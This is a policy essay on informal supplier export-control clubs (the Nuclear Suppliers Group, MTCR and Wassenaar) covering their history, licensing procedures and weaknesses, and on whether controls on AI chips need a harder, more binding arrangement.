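# Informal export-control clubs and whether controls on AI chips need anything harder

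## What an informal export-control club is

An export-control club is a group of supplier governments that agree, without a treaty, on which goods to license for export and on what conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones, the Australia Group covers goods that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a long list of industrial technology with military uses. These clubs are the main precedent for suppliers trying to withhold a technology together, as the United States and several allies have done since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips.

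### Licences, dual-use goods and the second supplier

Control over arms exports traditionally "flows from the principle of state sovereignty" (Voetelink 2022, *International Export Control Law*). Each government decides what may leave its territory and issues export licences, which give official permission to send a particular good to a particular buyer. A firm checks whether its product is on a control list, the technical list of items that need a licence. If it is, the firm applies, and officials approve, refuse or attach conditions. Most goods are not on any list. In the European Union in 2022, export controls covered 2 per cent of exports and stopped 0.04 per cent, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an introductory brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

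Tanks are easy to put on a control list, but dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or know-how with both civilian and military uses, are harder to control. Reitmann's nuclear examples are certain valves, pumps and lasers, and the shielded windows through which technicians watch radioactive material, which are as useful in a weapons laboratory as in a civilian one. The MTCR describes the technology in a space launch vehicle as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. A government cannot ban such goods outright without hurting ordinary industry, so its decision depends on who is buying them and for what purpose.

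A refusal also achieves very little if somebody else sells. If one country's officials turn down an order for a high-grade pump and the buyer goes to a competitor abroad, the country has lost the business without stopping the purchase. Reitmann writes that proliferators could "shop around" in this way. Officials can foresee this, which gives them a reason to approve the sale. So a club has a commercial purpose as well as a security one, because it lets a government refuse an order without handing it to a rival.

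### Three clubs and what prompted them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its parties to export certain nuclear goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing bomb-usable material, but the treaty doesn't define that phrase. From 1971, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what it covered. This nuclear club became known as the Zangger Committee. According to a history of the committee in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the group chose to be informal and to make no legally binding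 decisions, and one of its aims was to meet the treaty's terms "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The committee produced the trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Reitmann recounts that its plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water supplied by the United States. Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year. They didn't work through the Zangger Committee because it was for parties to the NPT, and France, a major supplier, was not one. A club not based on a treaty could include France, which is about the most concrete benefit of informality in this history.

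The London group published its guidelines in 1978 but, by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own account, did not meet regularly until 1991. It was revived because of Iraq, which, although a party to the NPT, had bought dual-use goods that were not on any nuclear control list and used them to build items that were. In 1992 the group added a second list, which covered 67 categories of dual-use goods according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

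According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the United States put domestic controls on missile technology in 1982. It brought in the other G7 governments in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Western committee that withheld technology from communist states. After the Cold War ended, CoCom's 17 members agreed in 1993 that an East-West embargo no longer made sense, and they invited Russia to join the replacement. By the Wassenaar Arrangement's own account, the founders broke off their first meeting in April 1996 for lack of consensus and adopted their basic document when they met again in July.

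| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Spread of missiles able to carry nuclear warheads | End of the Cold War |
| Founding year | 1975 | 1987 | 1996 |
| First participants | Seven: Canada, France, West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, the UK, the US | Seven: Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US | 33, Russia and the US among them |
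| Participants now | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| What it covers | Nuclear material, reactors, fuel-cycle plant; dual-use goods since 1992 | Rockets and unmanned aircraft, with their parts, materials, software and know-how | Arms (22 main entries) and nine categories of dual-use goods |
| Where its rules appear | IAEA circular INFCIRC/254, Parts 1 and 2 | Guidelines and a technical annex, on the club's website | "Initial Elements" and two control lists, on the club's website |

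Russia takes part in all three clubs, while China takes part only in the NSG, which it joined in 2004. India is in the MTCR and Wassenaar but has never been admitted to the NSG. The clubs have mostly stopped growing, and the MTCR has admitted only three states since 1998. Some countries outside the clubs also use their rules. Israel belongs to none of the three, but its defence export law refers directly to Wassenaar's two lists, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*.

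Many governments outside the arrangement resent it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace-research institute, reports that developing states regularly criticise supplier controls as an infringement of their right under the NPT to peaceful technology. China, itself an NSG participant, submitted UN General Assembly resolutions making this complaint, which passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. The NSG replies that almost all its participants' refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is a fair answer about refusals, but it leaves out the orders that buyers never placed because they expected to be refused.

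### What "informal" means

Participants in an informal export-control club make political commitments that are not legally binding. Nobody ratifies these commitments, no court hears complaints about them, and no inspectorate visits participants to check that their officials refuse the exports they said they would refuse. Governments that conclude a treaty, by contrast, sign and ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, and are then bound by international law. A state harmed by a breach can claim reparation and, if the parties have agreed to one, go to a court.

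The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding among states" and has no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification. If one government doubts another's conduct, the two discuss it. The NSG refers to "participating governments" rather than "members" because it is not a treaty body. Reitmann contrasts the NSG, which does not check whether participants apply its guidelines correctly, with the IAEA, whose inspectors check whether states keep their safeguards commitments.

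The clubs have hardly any staff. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the NSG's papers, the French government handles the MTCR's, and Wassenaar has what its *About Us* page calls "a small Secretariat". Governments, not the clubs, issue or refuse licences. The participants agree on a control list and on non-binding guidelines for when to refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, and each government then puts these into its own law. The participants make joint decisions, including whom to admit, by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by objecting.

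The commitments still matter. Both the NSG and the MTCR expect participants to abide by consensus decisions, and a government that sells what its partners have refused to sell will face their objections, though the pressure is only diplomatic.

### Three measures of hardness

An international arrangement can be informal in more than one way. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures an arrangement's hardness by its obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that other states can judge their conduct by legal standards and seek legal remedies. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what states must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or administrative bodies, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. An arrangement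 can be high on one of these and low on the others.

All three clubs rank near the bottom on obligation. Abbott and colleagues' scale places recommendations and guidelines second from the bottom, above only texts that expressly deny any intent to bind. The clubs have both guidelines and such denials. The closest any of them comes to a flat prohibition is the MTCR's ban on exporting factories for its most sensitive class of missiles, and participants accept even that voluntarily.

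An informal club's rules can be extremely precise and still bind nobody. The MTCR's strictest category covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, a threshold that an engineer can check. The NSG's dual-use entries are narrow technical descriptions, written to catch only items that are, in the group's terms, "significant" and "controllable". Wassenaar's lists are the longest of the three. In the nuclear case, the treaty imposed an obligation but did not say what equipment it covered, and an informal committee later specified the equipment in a non-binding list.

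That precision is mostly in the lists, and much less in the instructions about what to do with a listed item. The NSG's instructions are the firmest. Its rules for trigger-list goods set conditions, above all that a buyer state without nuclear weapons must have put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The MTCR applies a "strong presumption of denial" to its most sensitive category and asks participants for restraint on the rest. Wassenaar is the loosest. Its participants aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and technology, and each government judges for itself what counts as one. The lists are also open to interpretation, and *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) stresses that companies, regulators and other states all read them differently. Abbott and colleagues explain that vagueness matters more between states than inside one because there is no court or agency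 to consult, so governments interpret the rules that are supposed to govern their own conduct.

Delegation is low in all of these clubs, with one partial exception. The NSG makes IAEA safeguards a condition of supply, so an independent inspectorate checks the buyer, though nobody checks the seller. The MTCR has no independent check on either. Its participants ask the buyer for an assurance that it will use the goods as stated and will not pass them on without permission, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

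Abbott and colleagues recognise the combination of low obligation, high precision and low delegation. They do not classify the clubs, but their examples of this combination include technical standards and the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East-West accord on security and cooperation. US-Soviet arms control treaties are a step harder, being precise and binding but with little delegation. Abbott and colleagues say states sometimes settle for the softer form because it coordinates behaviour that everyone is happy to follow as long as others do, and sometimes because binding law is politically unattainable.

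The first reason fits export controls only in part. Nobody gains much by departing from a common technical standard, whereas a supplier that sells when the others have refused gets the order. Still, suppliers share an interest in having fewer nuclear-armed states, and each can reason that its own restraint is worthwhile only if the others hold back too. Whether an informal club holds together probably depends more on the strength of that shared interest, compared with the value of the sale, than on how the rules are drafted.

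Abbott and colleagues do not claim that scoring higher on the three measures is better, and they deliberately leave compliance out of their definition so that one can ask whether harder rules produce more of it. Joyner (2003), by contrast, argued that the clubs needed more formality to become effective, and that reform could supply it without seriously threatening sovereignty. The World Nuclear Association's *Export Controls Report*, written for the industry the controls apply to, likewise calls it regrettable that the rules are "soft law" outside any treaty.

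### The goods now in question

AI systems are trained and run on specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the resulting processing capacity is called compute. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips but generally do not make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and its main rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The fast memory beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

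Chipmaking equipment comes from an even narrower field of suppliers than the chips themselves. The critical machines are lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nikon of Japan is the main alternative to ASML for the previous generation, which uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. A few American and Japanese firms dominate the market for machines that etch, coat and inspect the silicon. China is the large exception to allied control, since Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces them, though they are less advanced than TSMC's. Outside China's own supply, five governments (the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) have jurisdiction over nearly everything a buyer would need.

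Wassenaar already covers AI chips on paper, since electronics and computers are two of its nine dual-use categories. But its membership is poorly suited to controlling them. Taiwan is not a participant, while Russia, which makes no advanced AI chips, is one and can block any decision. Compute controls also have no treaty or agency to support them, whereas the NSG could rely on a treaty that already obliged most states to accept safeguards and on an agency that already had inspectors. However, five suppliers are far easier to coordinate than the NSG's 48, and a buyer they all refuse has few alternatives.

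Hardening an arrangement means making it more binding (obligation), more precise, or more dependent on an independent body that checks and judges (delegation). Chip controls could be hardened in any of these ways. For example, allied governments could write their restrictions into binding law, or suppliers and buyers could accept inspection of data centres. With each change, participants would lose some of the discretion they have kept in every club so far. Do chip controls need to be harder than the clubs ever were?

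## How a voluntary guideline becomes a refused licence

Governments, not the clubs, issue and refuse export licences, so a club's rule takes effect only when a national licensing office applies it. Before that, specialists draft the rule, every participant agrees to it, and each government writes it into its own regulations. A government that refuses a licence then needs to tell the other participants, or the buyer can go to a supplier in another country.

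### Drafting and adopting a list entry

In the NSG, the Technical Experts Group, made up of nuclear scientists and practitioners from the participating governments, does the drafting. It works on questions from the Consultative Group, in which diplomats and officials from capitals meet at least twice a year. Typical questions, according to the NSG's account of itself (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), include whether an entry's technical limits are outdated and whether a new technology needs an entry. The experts also discuss deletions because, as Reitmann explains, some goods become so widely available that controlling them is no longer feasible.

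The plenary, the annual meeting of all participants, adopts the changes by consensus, and the chair asks the IAEA to publish them. The NSG has decided to publish revised lists every three years, and did so after its 2016, 2019 and 2022 plenaries. A more thorough review of both lists ran from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments.

The other two clubs also have expert groups, and much of their work is on small points. The March 2024 edition of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is 82 pages long and marks changes in only one entry, for maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Wassenaar's participants revised more in 2025, updating entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also dropped certain temperature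 sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

The wording of an entry determines how much trade it covers. In the missile annex, a part counts as "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A part is "usable in" a missile if it is suitable for one, even if it wasn't designed for that purpose. The annex's example is a military-specification memory circuit that could work in a guidance system. An entry for circuits "usable in" missiles would cover it, but one for "specially designed" circuits would not. A delegation can therefore do a lot to protect its exporters by arguing for the narrower term.

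### Putting the entry into national law

The Zangger Committee's members accepted their common rules in the 1970s by exchanging notes in which each declared that it would apply them through its own export law. The clubs still depend on national law. When a club adds an item to its control list, a member's exporters can ignore the addition until their government changes its regulations.

Writing an agreed change into national rules can take more than a year, even in a country with a large licensing bureaucracy. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the control list for dual-use goods. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) appeared on 29 March 2021, more than fifteen months after the plenary. Its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) appeared on 24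 February 2023, fourteen months after governments agreed the changes in December 2021. In the meantime, an exporter in one participating country may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another can ship freely. A delay this long probably does little harm with machine tools, but AI chips can go through a whole product generation in that time.

Participants don't agree on how far a list commits them. Wassenaar's founding text says that participants "will control all items" on its lists. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) says that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a "reference list", an aid to selecting goods for control. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked the other participants to remove its name.

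National law can also be stricter than the club's rule. Before an American firm can export missile-controlled goods to China, other than certain items for manned aircraft, the US government must certify to Congress that the sale will not harm the American space launch industry or measurably improve Chinese missile or space launch capabilities. Many governments outside the clubs copy the lists in full. Reitmann notes that they often do so through the European Union's dual-use regulation, which combines the lists of all the main clubs.

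No list covers everything a weapons programme might buy, so the clubs added "catch-all" rules, the MTCR in 2003 and the NSG in 2004. Under the MTCR's rule, a firm needs a licence to export an unlisted product if its government has told it that the product may be meant for a system that delivers nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A firm that already knows this must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The rule works only if the government or the firm suspects the buyer.

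### What the licensing office decides

For goods on the NSG's trigger list, the office applies mostly yes-or-no conditions. The buyer's government must formally assure the supplier that the goods will not contribute to a nuclear explosive. It must also protect nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, and pass the same conditions on to anyone it re-exports to. Suppliers also require full IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons. For equipment that enriches uranium or separates plutonium, they attach further conditions, such as an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Since 1994 suppliers have also agreed to refuse a sale that meets every condition unless they are satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation. Iraq's secret programme prompted that principle, as it had the dual-use list.

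The dual-use list has criteria instead of conditions. The office considers whether the goods suit the declared purpose, whether the buyer has taken part in clandestine purchasing, and whether the buyer's country has export controls good enough to prevent diversion. Judging whether a factory needs forty vacuum pumps is much harder than looking up whether a safeguards agreement exists, and two competent offices could reach different answers.

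The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny" exports in Category I, the most sensitive class, whatever their purpose. Governments may make exceptions "only on rare occasions". The supplier must then obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government and itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. For the less sensitive items in Category II, the office weighs six factors, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk of the goods reaching terrorists. The presumption of denial also applies to these items if the government judges that they are intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. According to the MTCR, suppliers should also obtain the buyer's agreement to an inspection after delivery, "where possible and if deemed necessary".

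The *Guidelines for Transfer* also provide that the decision "remains the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". The same government therefore applies the presumption and decides when an exception is justified.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no presumption of denial. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) make the decision to approve or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Participants promise "extreme vigilance" for the most sensitive goods, but under their own national conditions and criteria.

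### A worked example: the 280 km rocket

Suppose a firm applies to export a ballistic rocket whose brochure gives a range of 280 km with a payload of 600 kg. (The rocket and its figures are invented.) The Category I entry covers rockets that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. The Category II entry for complete rockets requires the same range with any payload. An official who checked only the brochure against the annex would conclude that neither entry applied, because 280 km is less than 300 km.

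That conclusion would be wrong, because both entries concern what a rocket can do, and the brochure describes only one way of loading it. The annex tells governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. With a lighter load, the same propellant pushes the rocket to a higher speed, so it flies farther. If the rocket can carry a load heavier than 500 kg for 300 km, it can therefore carry 500 kg at least as far. The official needs to know only the rocket's range with 500 kg on board to decide whether it is in Category I.

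Say the rocket weighs 1,000 kg empty and carries 1,690 kg of propellant, and its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres per second. Leaving out air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, its final speed *v* with a payload of *L* kilograms is

*v* = 2,300 × ln[(1,000 + 1,690 + *L*) / (1,000 + *L*)]

and its greatest range is *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

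| Payload | Final speed | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kg | 1,658 m/s | 280 km |
| 525 kg | 1,715 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 1,735 m/s | 307 km |

The rocket flies 307 km with 500 kg on board, so it belongs in Category I and the office should almost certainly refuse the sale. The brochure's figures would have put it outside the missile rules for complete rockets. If it had flown only 290 km with 500 kg but 330 km with 300 kg, it would have been in Category II, and the office would have weighed the sale on its merits.

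The annex also covers some of the seller's likely replies. The firm might offer to limit the rocket's range, for example with software that cuts the engine early, but governments have agreed to measure range without regard to "operational restrictions". They assume full tanks, the best trajectory and no wind. The firm might also say the warhead weighs only 480 kg. But for a rocket whose warhead does not separate in flight, payload also includes the warhead's removable supports, its arming and fuzing mechanisms, and any removable decoys, which could easily take the total past 500 kg.

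All of this assumes the office has the engineering data and someone who can use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, an old guidance page for exporters, tells applicants always to state the system's maximum range and payload. An office that relied on the brochure would have approved the rocket in good faith. Any control based on a performance threshold, including one for chips, has this weakness, because a seller can choose which figures to advertise.

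### Telling the others about a refusal

Undercutting means selling what another participant has refused to sell. The clubs have different rules on it, and none of them forbids it outright.

In 1992 the NSG's participants agreed to notify one another when they refused to export dual-use goods and not to approve such a sale "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification". The MTCR has a similar "no-undercut" policy, under which a partner must talk to the others before it considers selling a listed item that one of them has reported refusing. Under both rules, the second supplier may still sell after consulting, though it would have to explain itself to a partner that has just set out its reasons for refusing.

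Wassenaar's rule is much weaker. A refusal notice "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers", and a second supplier need not consult anyone before selling. If it approves an "essentially identical transaction" within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the participants, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, by which time the goods may have arrived. This duty applies only to the sensitive and very sensitive parts of the dual-use list.

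| | Test before approval | Report after a refusal | If another participant has refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG trigger list | Fixed conditions, including full IAEA safeguards | Exchange of information, outside the 1992 procedure | Consult |
| NSG dual-use list | Criteria for judging the risk of misuse | Notice to all participants | Consult before approving |
| MTCR Category I | Strong presumption of denial | Notice to all participants | Consult before considering the sale |
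| MTCR Category II | Case by case, on six factors | Notice to all participants | Consult before considering the sale |
| Wassenaar sensitive items | National discretion | Individual notice within 60 days | Free to sell, but must report it within 60 days |
| Other Wassenaar dual-use items | National discretion | Combined figures twice a year | Free to sell, with no report due |

A second supplier can use a refusal notice only if it identifies the customer. For Wassenaar's sensitive items, the suggested contents of a notice include the names and addresses of the buyer, any middlemen and the final user, along with the stated use and the reason for refusal. For the rest of the dual-use list, participants send combined figures twice a year, and the suggested contents are the destination country, the item, the number of licences refused, the quantity and the reason, but not the buyer's name. If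 a customer were refused an ordinary listed item in one country and tried another, the second licensing office might have a report of that refusal and still not recognise the applicant. Wassenaar's reports also cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement. For conventional arms, participants report deliveries every six months, but the procedures do not require them to report refusals.

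Consultation has limits even where it is the rule. According to the American office, partners consult before approving "the same or similar items to the same end-user". A buyer using a new front company would presumably look like a new end-user unless somebody had linked the two. The practice also doesn't cover catch-all refusals, although the office says many countries take them into account.

### Where the process breaks down

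In 2002 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the clubs. It found that participants reported their licensing decisions late and incompletely, and that the clubs lacked information on when and how participants put agreed controls into effect.

Reitmann's brief, written for the NSG's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, suggests that reporting has since become worse. He writes that governments share less information as tensions between them rise, and are unlikely to pass sensitive details to states they regard as rivals. The NSG has a secure online system for refusal notices, so the obstacle is political. A notice reveals what a government knows about a buyer, and perhaps hints at how it found out, and both Washington and Moscow can read it. Without the notices, Reitmann argues, national offices may apply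 the guidelines inconsistently, and proliferators can exploit the differences. The IAEA has long wanted access to the notices, which its inspectors could use to look for hidden programmes. The participants have not agreed to this because some of them worry about the security of the commercial information in the notices.

Each government's enforcement at home is harder to judge, because the clubs don't check it and nobody else does so systematically. Attendance at technical meetings gives some indirect evidence. Reitmann notes that some NSG participants do not regularly attend the Technical Experts Group and that others send their Vienna diplomats instead of specialists. A government that sends no specialists to these meetings may also lack them in its licensing office, though not necessarily.

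Exports that never pass through customs are particularly hard to control, such as a design that a firm emails abroad or an engineer explains to a foreign colleague. SIPRI's *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024) describes controlling such transfers in the missile field as a known challenge. The MTCR's participants have agreed to treat production know-how as strictly as the equipment itself, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so the controls vary in strength from country to country.

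Governments can also apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. A cruise missile burns more fuel near the ground than at high altitude, so a seller could quote a shorter range by assuming a low flight. After France and Britain sold Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile, the partners standardised how they calculate a cruise missile's range, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). Under the current annex, governments assume a one-way trip on the most fuel-efficient flight path. This change, made in 2002, settled the question for later sales.

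The NSG has had less success with two exceptions to its safeguards condition. A supplier may set the condition aside if an export is essential to a reactor's safety, or if the supply agreement predates the condition's introduction in 1992. Russia relied on both exceptions to supply India with reactor fuel and equipment in a series of deals from the late 1990s to 2007. Other participants objected that its pre-1992 agreement with India was only a framework for cooperation, with no specific supply commitments, and that Russia had not shown any danger to safety. In 2004 China relied on the pre-1992 exception to supply reactors to Pakistan and met a similar objection. The objectors seem to have had the better argument about the agreements, since a general promise to cooperate is not a contract for fuel, but they had no court or committee to take it to.

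In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the missile guidelines on its own, treating some Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which released them from the presumption of denial. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the change was partly meant to increase sales. Christopher Ford, a US official at the time, defended the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, published by New Paradigms Forum. He argued that many modern drones meet the 300 km and 500 kg definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was set up to prevent, and that the rule was "gravely out of date" for them.

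Ford has a point about the technology, since a slow surveillance drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear warhead. But the partners had not agreed to the change, so the same drone could now face a presumption of denial in one participating country and an ordinary review in another. Amending the text by consensus would have avoided this, but consensus had become hard to reach. SIPRI (2022) reports that geopolitical disputes had already upset the partners' fragile agreement on the regime's aims, and that decisions became harder still after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow partner.

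President Biden later went further and told federal agencies to be more flexible about exporting certain Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles to partners with strong export controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, his memorandum still excluded complete production facilities, the only export the guidelines prohibit outright.

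## The view that informal coordination is enough

Defenders of the clubs can accept the late reports, disputed exceptions and unilateral reinterpretations and still hold that a treaty would have done worse. They would compare the clubs with a treaty that suppliers could actually have negotiated and kept up to date, and there may have been no such treaty. They would say the same of AI chips, because the technology changes faster than nuclear technology ever did and far fewer governments need to agree.

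### Why governments avoid treaties

The political scientist Charles Lipson worked out the theory in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), an article that Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprinted in their collection *International Law and International Relations*. He starts from the fact that no court or police force makes states keep their agreements. A treaty and an informal deal both last only while each party gains more by keeping them than by leaving. What a treaty adds is a stake in reputation. Governments sign it in public and ratify it at home, so one that breaks it looks unreliable to every state it may want to bargain with later. The argument then runs:

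1. Because of reputation, a treaty has more hold over its parties than an informal agreement does, though nobody can enforce either.
2. Governments pay for that extra hold with slow negotiation and ratification, public scrutiny, and terms that are hard to change.
3. Sometimes governments need to act fast or quietly, or cannot predict who will gain from the terms in a few years' time.
4. In those cases a treaty costs more than its extra hold is worth.

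Therefore, in those cases, governments do better with an informal agreement, however important the subject.

Lipson supports the second premise by pointing to how long arms control treaties took to negotiate. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years, the NPT more than three, and SALT II, a US-Soviet limit on nuclear missiles and bombers, seven. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the two governments kept observing it informally past its intended expiration date, although President Reagan accused the Soviets of violating it. In Lipson's most dramatic case, the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement through an exchange of letters and a secret oral promise about American missiles in Turkey.

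The third premise matters most for chips. Lipson thinks treaties suited the superpowers' arms control because weapons take years to build and each side could watch the other build them, so both could estimate what they would give up by accepting a limit. He contrasts this with OPEC, which keeps its oil quotas informal so that it can change them as the market moves. Controls on AI chips look more like OPEC's quotas because they too need frequent changes. The United States first set performance thresholds for exports to China in October 2022 and had to rewrite them a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. A treaty with the same thresholds would have been out of date before most parliaments had voted on it.

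The speed of chip development is an argument against writing thresholds into a treaty's main text, but only a partial argument against having a treaty. A treaty can put its technical limits where the parties can change them without ratifying again. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, allows its parties to tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them.

### Bodies with meetings but no powers

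Lipson wrote about single bargains. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, ask why governments also set up standing bodies and then give them no authority. By their definition, such a body is a group of states that share an expectation about its purpose without a binding agreement, meet regularly, and have no independent secretariat. They list 29 examples, among them the G20 and the NSG. Their reasoning comes to this:

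1. States want the gains from acting together at the lowest cost in independence and bargaining effort.
2. An informal body is cheaper on both counts. Its members give up less autonomy, can adjust when circumstances change, decide for themselves what outsiders learn, and spend less on negotiation.
3. Regular meetings are still enough for officials to exchange information and settle on a common line, which each state then carries out itself or through some formal organisation.

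Where states agree on the purpose and can act on it at home, an informal body is often the better choice, and trying to formalise it may damage it.

In a later chapter, *Soft Pooling* (2024), Vabulas and Snidal distinguish deciding together from authorising somebody else to act. States can decide together without delegating in this way or creating any legal duty. The clubs' plenaries fit this description well.

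The clubs' history supports the third premise well, because their informal rules have repeatedly ended up in harder law. Alberque and Wright (2021) point out in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that the missile regime's technical annex became the basis for stricter missile controls under UN Security Council resolutions. The NSG adopted its full-scope safeguards condition in 1992, and the parties to the NPT, a body with more authority, endorsed the same policy at their 1995 conference.

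Vabulas and Snidal accept that a thin organisation can struggle with issues complex enough to need a bureaucracy, and they don't claim that informal bodies are better in general. Roger (2016) makes a sharper criticism in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. He is dissatisfied with explanations that start from the benefits of informal bodies and conclude that states chose them for those benefits. He looks instead at who prefers informality and who has the power to get it, chiefly officials in powerful states. Lipson's account gives this some support, since he observes that informal agreements move power from legislatures to executives. Ministries might therefore choose an informal chip arrangement because it is convenient for them, whether or not it is adequate.

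### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group rewrote its rules

Defenders say that informal bodies adapt, and the NSG has made three large revisions that put this to the test.

Nuclear suppliers wrote their first set of guidelines in response to India's nuclear test of May 1974. They began meeting in 1975, agreed the text in 1977 and sent it to the IAEA for publication in 1978, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, writes in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) that the drafting took only a few weeks. The suppliers adopted the Zangger Committee's trigger list and added rules on the physical protection of nuclear material, on resale, and on the technology for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and making heavy water. Counted from the first meeting, the process took about as long as the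 NPT negotiations, but the guidelines did not need ratification.

The group then stopped meeting for thirteen years, but a defender can argue that a shared interest kept the two superpowers cooperating without meetings. Hibbs recounts that Moscow and Washington kept applying the guidelines through the 1980s, under an understanding that they would keep their rivalry out of nuclear supply. Together they pursued a West German exporter who was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan on false end-user declarations. When the Soviet government found officials in Ukraine shipping heavy water in lots just under 1,000 kilograms, the amount at which the controls applied, it cracked down on them.

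However, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not updating its lists either, and Iraq was buying goods that were not on them. The discovery of these purchases prompted the second revision. The group reconvened in 1991 and, at Warsaw in 1992, adopted the dual-use list and the condition of full-scope safeguards. Until then, a supplier had to ensure only that inspectors could check what it had sold. The new condition, as NTI describes it, also covered the buyer's other present and future nuclear activities. The change took about a year, which was fast for 1990s diplomacy, but Iraq had already made its purchases.

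The third revision concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield material for bombs. The 1978 guidelines asked suppliers only for restraint in selling this technology. In February 2004, after the exposure of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in enrichment equipment, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell the technology to any state without a working plant of its own. Several participants would not accept a permanent division between states that could enrich and those that could not. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, examines the negotiations that followed, which ended in June 2011 at a plenary in Noordwijk. Instead of a ban, the group adopted criteria that require a buyer to belong to the NPT, be in good standing with the IAEA, and have an Additional Protocol in force. To satisfy Argentina and Brazil,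 which had not signed an Additional Protocol, the text also accepts a regional inspection arrangement until one is in force.

| Revision | Trigger | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidelines, 1978 | India's nuclear test, 1974 | About two years of talks to agree, a third to publish | Common conditions of supply; rules on resale, physical protection and sensitive technology |
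| Dual-use list and full-scope safeguards, 1992 | Exposure of Iraq's purchases, 1991 | About one year | Controls on dual-use goods; safeguards on everything the buyer has |
| Enrichment and reprocessing criteria, 2011 | Exposure of the Khan network and the US proposal, 2004 | About seven years | Fixed criteria in place of a general call for restraint |

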